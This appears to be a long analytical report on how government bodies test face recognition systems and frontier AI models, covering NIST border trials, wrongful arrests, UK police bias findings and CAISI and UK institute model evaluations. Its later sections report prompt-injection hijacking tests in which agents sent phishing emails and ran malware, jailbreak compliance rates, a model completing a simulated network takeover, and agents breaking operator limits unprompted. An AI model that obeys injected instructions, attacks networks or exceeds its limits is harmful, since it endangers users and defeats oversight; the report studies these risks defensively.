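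Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) simulated this with real border photos in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Interagency Report 8381). They made up 567 flights of 420 people each, enrolled everyone with photos taken on arrival in the United States, and searched with photos taken on departure. Everyone on a simulated flight held travel documents from the same region, because passengers to Japan, for example, look more alike than random travellers do. At the threshold they used, one in 3,333 people who were not on the flight would match somebody who was. A second simulation enrolled 42,000 people, as an airport security checkpoint might.

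The table gives the share of travellers the software failed to match.

| Algorithm | Flight, all earlier photos | Flight, one photo each | Checkpoint, one photo each |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-10 (2021) | 0.02% | 0.13% | 0.61% |
| Idemia-8 (2021) | 0.02% | 0.15% | 0.49% |
| Microsoft-6 (2018) | 0.23% | 0.71% | 3.21% |
| NEC-3 (2018) | 0.99% | 1.29% | 1.78% |
| Neurotechnology-7 (2019) | 1.02% | 2.02% | 31.93% |

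With one photo per passenger, VisionLabs' algorithm recognized every passenger on 428 of the 567 flights. NEC-3, the leading algorithm on mugshots in 2018, missed about ten times as many people, so the mugshot ranking would have been a poor guide for an airport choosing software. Microsoft's algorithm did better than NEC-3 at the gate but worse at the checkpoint.

A 2007 US law requires the government to verify 97% of travellers' exits, and nearly all the algorithms reached that level on the simulated flights. But Grother and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether the real system complies. NIST had only prototypes, and could not confirm that any had been installed. It also lacked the passport and visa portraits that a real system can use, which would probably have made matching easier. On the other hand, airline staff sometimes sent very tall or short passengers, and those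 with children, to the manual desk, so the departure photos may leave out some of the hardest cases.

NIST also observed boarding at five airports in June 2019. Some cameras took no picture, and others took one only after the passenger had stepped away and come back. Children stood on tiptoe to reach cameras mounted more than five feet up. Sometimes a camera photographed a member of the gate staff, and the software matched that person to a passenger.

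Failures like these can swamp the differences between algorithms. If the camera gets no usable photo of a share c of passengers, and the software misses a share f of the rest, the share left unidentified is

c + (1 − c) · f

If c is 5%, an invented figure, the system fails to identify 6.2% of passengers with NEC-3's miss rate of 1.29% and 5.1% with VisionLabs' 0.13%. VisionLabs' miss rate is a tenth of NEC-3's, but total failures are less than a fifth lower.

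DHS measures whole systems in scenario tests at the Maryland Test Facility. In 2020 it tested 60 combinations of cameras and matching software on 582 volunteers, and counted anyone the camera failed to photograph as a failure. DHS reported that the median combination identified about 93% of volunteers without face masks, and the best nearly 100%. With masks, the figures were 77% and 96%. The volunteers and the task differed from NIST's, so the gap between the two agencies' results can't be attributed entirely to cameras. But the result for the best combination shows that a good camera need not add many errors. ID Tech Wire reports that Paravision's software identified everyone in a later DHS test, whatever their race or sex.

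Grother and colleagues suggest two ways to find out how well the real gates work. Observers could stand at them and count, or the border agency could give a laboratory its actual photos and software. NIST and its partners planned the laboratory test in 2019 but abandoned it, partly because of the pandemic.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Police arrested Robert Williams for the theft in January 2020, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours, although he was innocent. Kashmir Hill described the case in a June 2020 New York Times article, *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*.

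| Step | What happened | What NIST's search tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | The state police searched with a dim still from the shop's video, showing a man in a baseball cap | Accuracy on some poor photos, such as webcam and amateur pictures |
| Candidate list | The software returned Williams's driver's licence photo among its candidates | How often the right person, if on file, appears near the top |
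| Human review | An examiner picked Williams as an investigative lead | Nothing |
| Corroboration | Detroit police put his photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who chose him | Nothing |

It's debatable whether the software failed, because a search without a threshold always returns somebody and nobody knows whether the real thief was on file. Hill reports that the state's system contained algorithms from NEC and Rank One, and NIST had tested software from both companies. Detroit's detectives could have learned from a good score for either how often such a search finds a person who is in the database. But they needed to know how likely it was that this candidate was the thief, which also depends on the photo and on whether the thief was on file.

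James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. His figure was rough and not based on measurement, but it is far higher than the rank-1 miss rates below 1% in NIST's mugshot tests. Both figures could be right, because NIST counts misses only in searches for people who are on file, and its mugshots are far better than stills from shop cameras.

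The worst failure came at the last step, the line-up. The state police had marked their report as a lead that did not justify an arrest. The contractor who identified Williams had seen only video of the theft. Face recognition software selects people who look like the photo, so they will also look right to a witness who knows the thief only from the same photo. The line-up therefore added almost no independent evidence. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to stop making arrests based only on a face search, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

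#### How well people check candidate lists

Police forces and governments often point to human review as the safeguard against false matches. White and colleagues tested reviewers in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using candidate lists from a system that screens Australian passport applications. Students picked the wrong face, or missed the right one, in more than half of their decisions about adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

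Software makes the reviewer's job harder as well as easier. It lists the most similar faces out of millions, so the comparisons are rarely easy. A better algorithm would find the right person more often, but it would also return more convincing lookalikes when that person isn't on file.

In 2018, Phillips and colleagues at NIST and elsewhere separately measured how well people compare difficult pairs of face photos. Trained examiners did much better than students, and combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's gave better results than combining two examiners'. The examiners had months to work on twenty pairs, so an officer with a long list and little time may do much worse.

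### Rite Aid's watchlist

Between 2012 and 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of theft or other trouble. When the software found a match, it sent staff an alert with instructions to watch the customer, ask them to leave or call the police. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of failing to prevent harm from false matches.

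According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it or ask its suppliers whether they had. One supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Staff enrolled people using poor images, including stills from security cameras and photos taken on phones. The system produced thousands of false alerts, and the company did not track how often they occurred. After one false alert, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also said that false alerts were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

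One entry on the watchlist produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. Nobody could have visited all those shops in that time, so at least some of the alerts were false. One bad photo in a shared database can match many strangers and trigger false alerts across a whole country. A test on good portraits won't reveal this risk, but counting the alerts for each enrolled person would reveal it within days.

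With a NIST score, Rite Aid would at least have known whether its algorithm was among the many poor ones on the market. But in NIST's 2018 results, leading algorithms missed about 30% of people in press and amateur photos, and Rite Aid's photos were probably worse, so the company needed a trial in its own shops. Rite Aid denied the allegations and said they concerned a pilot that it had ended years before. It settled, so no court tested the FTC's account. The settlement banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the photos.

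### British police searches

British police can search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database and run around 25,000 face searches a month. The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's equivalent of NIST for measurement standards, to test the software the police use. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results for version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec.

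NPL photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets with a custody-style camera, a police phone and an ordinary camera, and also used the volunteers' selfies. It mixed these images with about 180,000 real custody photos, about 30,000 from each of six groups defined by sex and ethnicity. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers it had left out.

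With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 99.9% of searches. The table shows the results with a threshold. The last five columns give the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

| Threshold | Right person found | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
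| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80 the rate for Black men was 0.4%, so the high figure for Black people comes almost entirely from Black women. These differences harm people whose photos are in the database, because the software wrongly offers them as suspects.

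Newspapers reported that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the rate for white women at the 0.80 setting was about 0.1%, with a standard error just as large, as one would expect if a single volunteer had caused all the errors. The ratio also falls to 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70. The evidence that Black women fare worse is strong at all three settings, but no single ratio describes the size of the difference.

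The real database would change the ratio again. If the mix of people in its photos matches the arrest figures NPL quotes, it holds about 85 times as many photos of white women as the test database did, but only about six times as many of Black women. NPL found that most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person searched for. If the software compares faces one by one, false positives should therefore be more common for both groups than in the test, and the ratio between their rates should be roughly one-thirteenth as large.

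#### What the police did with the results

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey describe what happened before NPL's report came out. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and their national council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were losing leads. A month later the council reversed the change.

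That drop is hard to interpret from NPL's figures. On NPL's photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only about 7% of correct matches. If the same were true of police photos, most of the lost leads must have been false. But NPL's photos had about 200 pixels between the eyes and were mostly in focus, whereas police search with doorbell and security footage. Genuine matches from such footage may score much lower, in which case the higher threshold did make police miss real suspects. Someone could have settled this by following up a sample of the lost leads, but the documents Wilding and Boffey describe give only the fall in the number of leads.

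The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, has not disclosed the threshold now in use. Its *Summary* (2025) of the test says that the operational setting finds the right person, if enrolled, in over 99% of searches. On NPL's photos, achieving that rate requires a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, the range in which the group differences are large. The *Summary* describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

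The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only days before publication. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite regular meetings.

The police reissued their training and guidance on face searches. The government asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. According to a second *Summary* (2025), the Home Office compared bidders' software in its own test environment, and NPL then found settings at which the chosen version showed no significant variation between groups. Police forces are due to get it from 2027. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office also promised a watchdog and a legal requirement for independent bias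 testing.

The Home Office now calls the new algorithm "without bias", but a test of this kind cannot show that. NPL counts a system as equitable if the differences it finds are not statistically significant, and a smaller test is less likely to find significant differences. With the old software at 0.85, for example, 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for white people gave false positives, but NPL judged the variation too small to be significant. The test included 60 Black women, so by the rule of three, even an algorithm that wrongly matched none of them might still wrongly match one Black woman in twenty.

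The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries before anyone acted on it. Others checked too little, and some users searched with blurred photos or photos of several people. Detroit had the same weaknesses. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the database by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match.

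#### Cameras in the street

Live systems compare every passer-by with a watchlist. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised 89% of volunteers on the watchlist as they walked past. It raised a false alarm for about one passer-by in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the list, and about one in 6,000 with 10,000 people. The false alarm rate therefore rose in proportion to the size of the list, as NIST's simple model predicts.

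The Met uses a threshold of 0.60 for live cameras, and NPL found no significant difference between groups at that setting. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that at 0.58 and 0.56, false alarms became more common and fell disproportionately on Black people. A small change in the threshold can therefore bring back a disparity that the published result seems to rule out. Science & Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* describes a similar pattern in NPL's 2026 test of Corsight's live system. NPL tested thresholds of 50, 55 and 63 and found no significant differences between groups at the two higher ones.

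Results in use vary more than the laboratory figures suggest. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The Home Office says fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months. The difference may have little to do with accuracy, because a camera can only find wanted people who walk past it. The rail trial's single false match is reassuring, but nobody can calculate its miss rate without knowing how many people on the watchlist went by unnoticed.

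In August 2026 the data protection regulator reported on audits of five police forces. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) lists accuracy and bias checks among the areas that still needed urgent attention.

### NIST scores in contracts and laws

The two British forces used NIST's results sensibly. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) explains that NIST had already shown them their supplier's algorithm performed well, and that they went to NPL to find out how it would perform in their own operations.

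Virginia went further and wrote the tests into law. A 2022 statute allows local police to use only face recognition that NIST has evaluated. The algorithm must have achieved at least 98% true positives on a relevant NIST dataset, with "minimal performance variations" between groups. But the law sets no limit on false positives, and almost any software can find 98% of the right people if the threshold is low enough. On NPL's photos, the old Cognitec software found 99% of them at a setting that gave false positives in a tenth of searches for Black women. The clause on variations might exclude that software, but the law doesn't define "minimal". A better rule would require 98% true positives at a specified false positive rate, for a specified database size and kind of photo.

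Such a law also relies on the police running the software NIST tested, although developers may submit one version and sell another. Even without deception, the versions can differ if the police use outdated software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using version 5.5 with the British database when 5.9 was current. The newer version contained a later algorithm, and Cognitec said that upgrades since 5.5 had greatly reduced bias. Cognitec's latest NIST score would therefore have been for different software from what the police were using.

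Grother and colleagues advise buyers to write upgrades into their contracts because accuracy improves quickly. That would help buyers avoid relying on outdated software, but each upgrade also makes earlier local tests out of date. A contract could require the supplier to name the NIST submission that matches each release and to let the buyer test every upgrade on the same set of its own photos.

### Whose photos are they?

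Keyes, Stevens and Wernimont objected to NIST's test data in a 2019 article for Slate, *The Government Is Using the Most Vulnerable People to Test Facial Recognition Software*. They pointed out that the photos showed people under arrest, visa applicants and sexually exploited children, none of whom had agreed to help companies improve their products. Many of those arrested were never convicted, and visa applicants can hardly refuse to be photographed.

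NIST replied that other government agencies collect the images for their own work, and that it protects the images and follows the rules on research. Its research protections office reviewed the plan for the boarding study and decided that it was not human subjects research. The photos had no names attached, and developers never see the hidden test sets. These safeguards address the worry about leaks fairly well, but not the objection about consent. A project can fall outside the legal definition of human subjects research and still use people's faces in a way they would have refused.

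The stronger defence is that police and border agencies will use the software on these same groups, and a test that leaves those groups out could miss errors that harm them. Tests on exploitation images can help investigators find victims, and volunteers can't supply such images. Tests also need many people to measure rare errors. NPL obtained informed consent from its 401 volunteers, but they were too few for this, and NPL still needed 180,000 custody photos to fill the database.

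These arguments justify limited use of official photos better than unlimited use. NIST could use volunteers for questions that need only a few thousand people, and reserve mugshots and visa photos for measuring very low error rates. Agencies could tell people that their photos may be used in tests, and delete photos they should no longer hold. The British inspectors found that police had kept custody photos they should have deleted.

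### The National Academies' judgement

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the technology in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) at the request of DHS and the FBI. Their committee found that accuracy had improved greatly and that the best algorithms had much smaller differences between groups, but that false matches were still more common for some groups. It wanted NIST to keep testing vigorously because it believed testing had helped bring about these improvements.

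Most of the committee's other advice concerned things that NIST's accuracy tests don't measure. It called for minimum quality standards for the photos police use in searches, training and certification for the people who review matches, and limits on how much weight a match can carry, saying it should be only part of the basis for an arrest. It also wanted the federal government to consider new laws, because even perfectly accurate software can threaten privacy and civil liberties.

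The cases support that division of labour. NIST's scores are a reasonable guide to how face recognition will work at an airport gate once someone has measured how the cameras perform, because passengers cooperate and staff can check a passport when the software fails. The scores are a much weaker guide to a police search using a still from a shop video, because the outcome depends on what officers do with the list of possible matches.

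## Government tests of frontier AI models so far

In 2023, governments began testing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Two bodies have the longest published record. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST that began as the US AI Safety Institute. The other is Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

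Neither can force a developer to hand over a model. They test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and otherwise use models that anyone can buy access to or download. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run these "open-weight" models. CAISI's main published evaluations are of such models, which it could test without the developer's consent.

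President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The plan also asked CAISI to assess how widely people use foreign AI and whether it has security flaws. CAISI is also the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing.

### CAISI's troubles in 2026

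CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

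In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models. The Wall Street Journal reported that this was a pause while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. ABC News reported that CAISI had still not resumed publishing the reviews in November.

By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI. That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the arrangement had begun with a request for staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the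 arrangement will let politics or the industry influence the center's findings, while others hope it will bring the center more attention and money.

### DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with three models from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) and one from Anthropic (Opus 4). The 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, included public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. The results were meant to help companies and agencies choose a model, and to help the government judge how far behind China was.

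NIST reports these main findings:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can it do the work? | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| What does it cost? | One US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance |
| Can an attacker hijack it? | Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
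| Will it help with a harmful request? | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of requests and US models with 8% |
| Does it repeat propaganda? | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

An agent is a model that can act through software tools, for example by reading and sending email. In a hijacking test, the tester hides instructions in material that the agent reads while doing an ordinary task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model complies despite being trained to refuse.

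The jailbreak result is the easiest to use because the announcement gives both rates. For hijacking, it gives only a ratio. If the US models followed 1% of the malicious instructions, DeepSeek's followed about 12%, but if the US models followed 8%, DeepSeek's followed nearly all of them. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would respond differently to those two cases. "Over 20% more tasks" is also unclear, since it could mean a rise from 50% to 60% or from 50% to 70%. The announcement gives no margins of error for any of these figures.

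The propaganda test also depends on someone's judgement of which narratives are inaccurate, which is harder to check than whether a program runs.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A reader could reasonably worry that his department would choose tests to support that message. The performance findings are easier to trust than the slogan because other laboratories can run the public benchmarks on the same downloaded weights, although they cannot run the private benchmarks.

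Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but less capable than the leading American models.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026

NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* on May 1, 2026, a few weeks before the order to stop. The report describes the evaluation method in much more detail than the 2025 announcement did.

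CAISI ran the model on rented cloud processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends. A badly configured model can look less capable than it is, so CAISI first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For tasks that need an agent, it gave every model the same agent software and a fixed budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

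The evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five fields. Scores are the percentage of tasks solved, with each model set to reason for as long as it could, or almost as long.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
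| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 | no result |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Overall capability estimate | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

NIST concludes that V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures show V4 performing as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

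#### How CAISI gets one number from nine benchmarks

The overall estimate comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. Each model i has a capability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI then stretches the scale so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4, so if V4 has an even chance of solving a task, Opus should solve it about 75% of the time. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 and should solve it about 93% of the time.

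V4 also scores 51 points above GPT-5.4 mini, but if the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on that difference is √(28² + 46²), or about 54 points. The data therefore don't show which is better, and NIST rightly calls them similar.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model, which the table gives some reason to doubt. Opus 4.6 is far ahead of V4 overall, but V4 beat it on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience. Some of those differences are small enough to be luck, but none of the four suggests that V4 is months behind Opus. Most of the lag comes from hacking, program translation and abstract puzzles. The margin of ±28 doesn't cover the possibility that a single scale is wrong for these models, because it is calculated on the assumption that a single scale is right.

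The result also depends on CAISI's weighting, which gives each of the five fields an equal share and divides that share equally among the field's benchmarks. Of the nine benchmarks in the table, the abstract puzzles therefore count for a fifth of the total and each mathematics benchmark for a fifteenth. The three benchmarks with V4's largest deficits together carry half the weight. This weighting is defensible, because three similar mathematics contests shouldn't count three times, but somebody who wanted a model for mathematics would draw a very different conclusion from the same results.

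#### Why DeepSeek's figures look better

CAISI's explanation is that its tests include material developers haven't seen. PortBench is private, and the puzzle set is "semi-private", meaning a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. V4 did badly on both. A developer can raise its score on a public benchmark by training on its tasks or similar ones, and this pattern would be expected if DeepSeek had done that.

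This isn't proof, because V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from 285 existing challenges on a university's cybersecurity platform. ("CTF" stands for capture the flag, a contest in which players break into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text.) V4 may be worse at long tasks that need an agent, and DeepSeek may have chosen to publish the benchmarks on which V4 did well. CAISI chose its benchmarks beforehand, which protects it from the charge of picking them by result but doesn't settle whether its set or DeepSeek's gives the fairer picture.

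Another weakness of the hacking score is that CAISI ran V4 on only some of the challenges and used the statistical model to estimate the rest, so the 32% is partly a prediction. NIST discloses this in a note. It also warns that CAISI's SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets. V4's 74% on SWE-Bench therefore reflects CAISI's setup as well as the model.

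#### A finding that changed

In 2025 CAISI found that a US model cost less than DeepSeek's for similar work. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This was unwelcome to a government that had called American AI dominant, so its publication is modest evidence that CAISI reported what it found.

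The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failures. It also includes only one US model, GPT-5.4 mini, because CAISI excluded US models that did much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token.

### A British test of Claude Mythos Preview

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The publication Transformer calls it the British government's primary office for overseeing frontier AI. It has no statutory power to demand a model, so it relies on developers to give it access. In 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results.

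In April 2026 the institute published a test of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited access to the model because of its hacking ability, and governments and companies wanted to know how worried to be. The model succeeded 73% of the time on capture-the-flag challenges that the institute rates as expert level.

Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links many steps. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was next, with an average of 16.

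Ten attempts are enough to prove that the model can do it, but too few to estimate precisely how often. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is probably the better basis for comparing models, because even failed attempts count toward it.

The main objection, which the institute itself pointed out, is that its network had no defenders watching it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result is therefore evidence about small, poorly defended networks, and it doesn't show whether the model could succeed against a bank with a good security team.

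### NIST's guidance for testers

NIST has also been writing voluntary guidance on how to run such tests, in a series of documents numbered AI 800. Most of the documents are still drafts.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | How developers should manage the risk of misuse | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | How to run automated benchmarks | First public draft, January 2026 |
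| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for benchmark results | Published, February 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | How to measure "uplift" | First public draft, November 2026 |

NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists AI 800-1, which is mainly about what developers should do with a risky model. The other three documents are about measurement. The last has a new number because it came out after CAISI changed its name. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Uplift is the extra success people have at a task when AI helps them.

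#### Running a benchmark

AI 800-2 is for technical staff who test models, whether they work for a developer, a customer or an independent laboratory. It covers the three stages of a test: deciding what to measure and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the advice draws on CAISI's work with American AI companies. It also says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge, and asks readers which of the listed practices are established and which are new.

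Civil rights and civil society groups welcomed the draft in *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and asked NIST to strengthen and widen it. Researchers at Princeton University sent *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on their work on the reliability of AI agents. Reliability is easy to miss in a benchmark average. An agent that books the right flight in 80% of attempts might succeed every time on four routes out of five and fail on the fifth, or it might fail unpredictably on all of them. A travel company could work around only the first kind of failure.

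#### Two meanings of accuracy

To separate those two cases, AI 800-3 starts by distinguishing two things that a score such as 80% can measure. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the document, calls them benchmark accuracy (how well the model does on the questions in the benchmark) and generalized accuracy (how well it would do on all questions of the same kind).

An invented example shows the difference. Two models each get 80% right on a 200-question benchmark. Model A always answers the same 160 questions correctly and the other 40 wrong, while Model B has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly.

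| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, one try per question | 80%, with no uncertainty | 80% ± 5.5 points |
| Generalized accuracy, one try per question | 80% ± 5.5 points | 80% ± 5.5 points |
| Generalized accuracy, ten tries per question | 80% ± 5.5 points | 80% ± 1.8 points |

Model A gets the same 160 questions right on every run, so its accuracy on this benchmark is known exactly. But a different set of 200 questions might have included more that it can't answer, and repeating the old questions doesn't reduce that uncertainty. The uncertainty about model B's accuracy comes entirely from chance on each attempt, so more attempts reduce it.

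The usual margin of error, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, suits generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on questions of that kind in general. Testers who apply it to benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on the fixed set of questions in the test, make their results look less certain than they are. The opposite mistake is probably more harmful. A buyer may see a clear difference between two models on a fixed set of questions and wrongly conclude that the data show one is better at such questions in general.

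A tester with one try per question can't tell A from B, so AI 800-3 recommends several tries per question and a generalized linear mixed model. Its simplest form gives each question a difficulty and each AI model a capability, much like the formula behind the V4 estimate, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. This method can give narrower margins of error than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions. Researchers in medicine and psychology have long used such statistical models, but few AI testers do.

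NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, like model A, but were less consistent on the arguments, more like model B. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest, and the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models. That might mean that different things are difficult for people and models, or that the labels were poor.

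AI 800-3 asks testers to say which kind of accuracy they are reporting, which statistical model they used and what it assumes. I think this advice is sound and easy to follow. Its weak point is the idea of a wider population of similar questions. People wrote the questions in GPQA-Diamond and then kept the ones that experts could answer and other people couldn't, so they aren't a random sample of all hard science questions. A margin of error for generalized accuracy is valid for the population this process represents, but it's hard to say what that population is.

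#### Other work since June

CAISI's successor, CAISSI, has continued to produce tests and guidance, but its model reviews remain private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks, in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISSI. The same month, CAISSI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test powerful agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers cases in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to, and advises testers to verify their containment before they resume.

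In July, another part of NIST started its own programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data withheld from their developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will begin with models that handle both images and text.

### What the public can't see

The most consequential American tests are now secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works:

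1. National security agencies develop classified benchmarks and a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach the threshold. These become "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks developers taking part to give it access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

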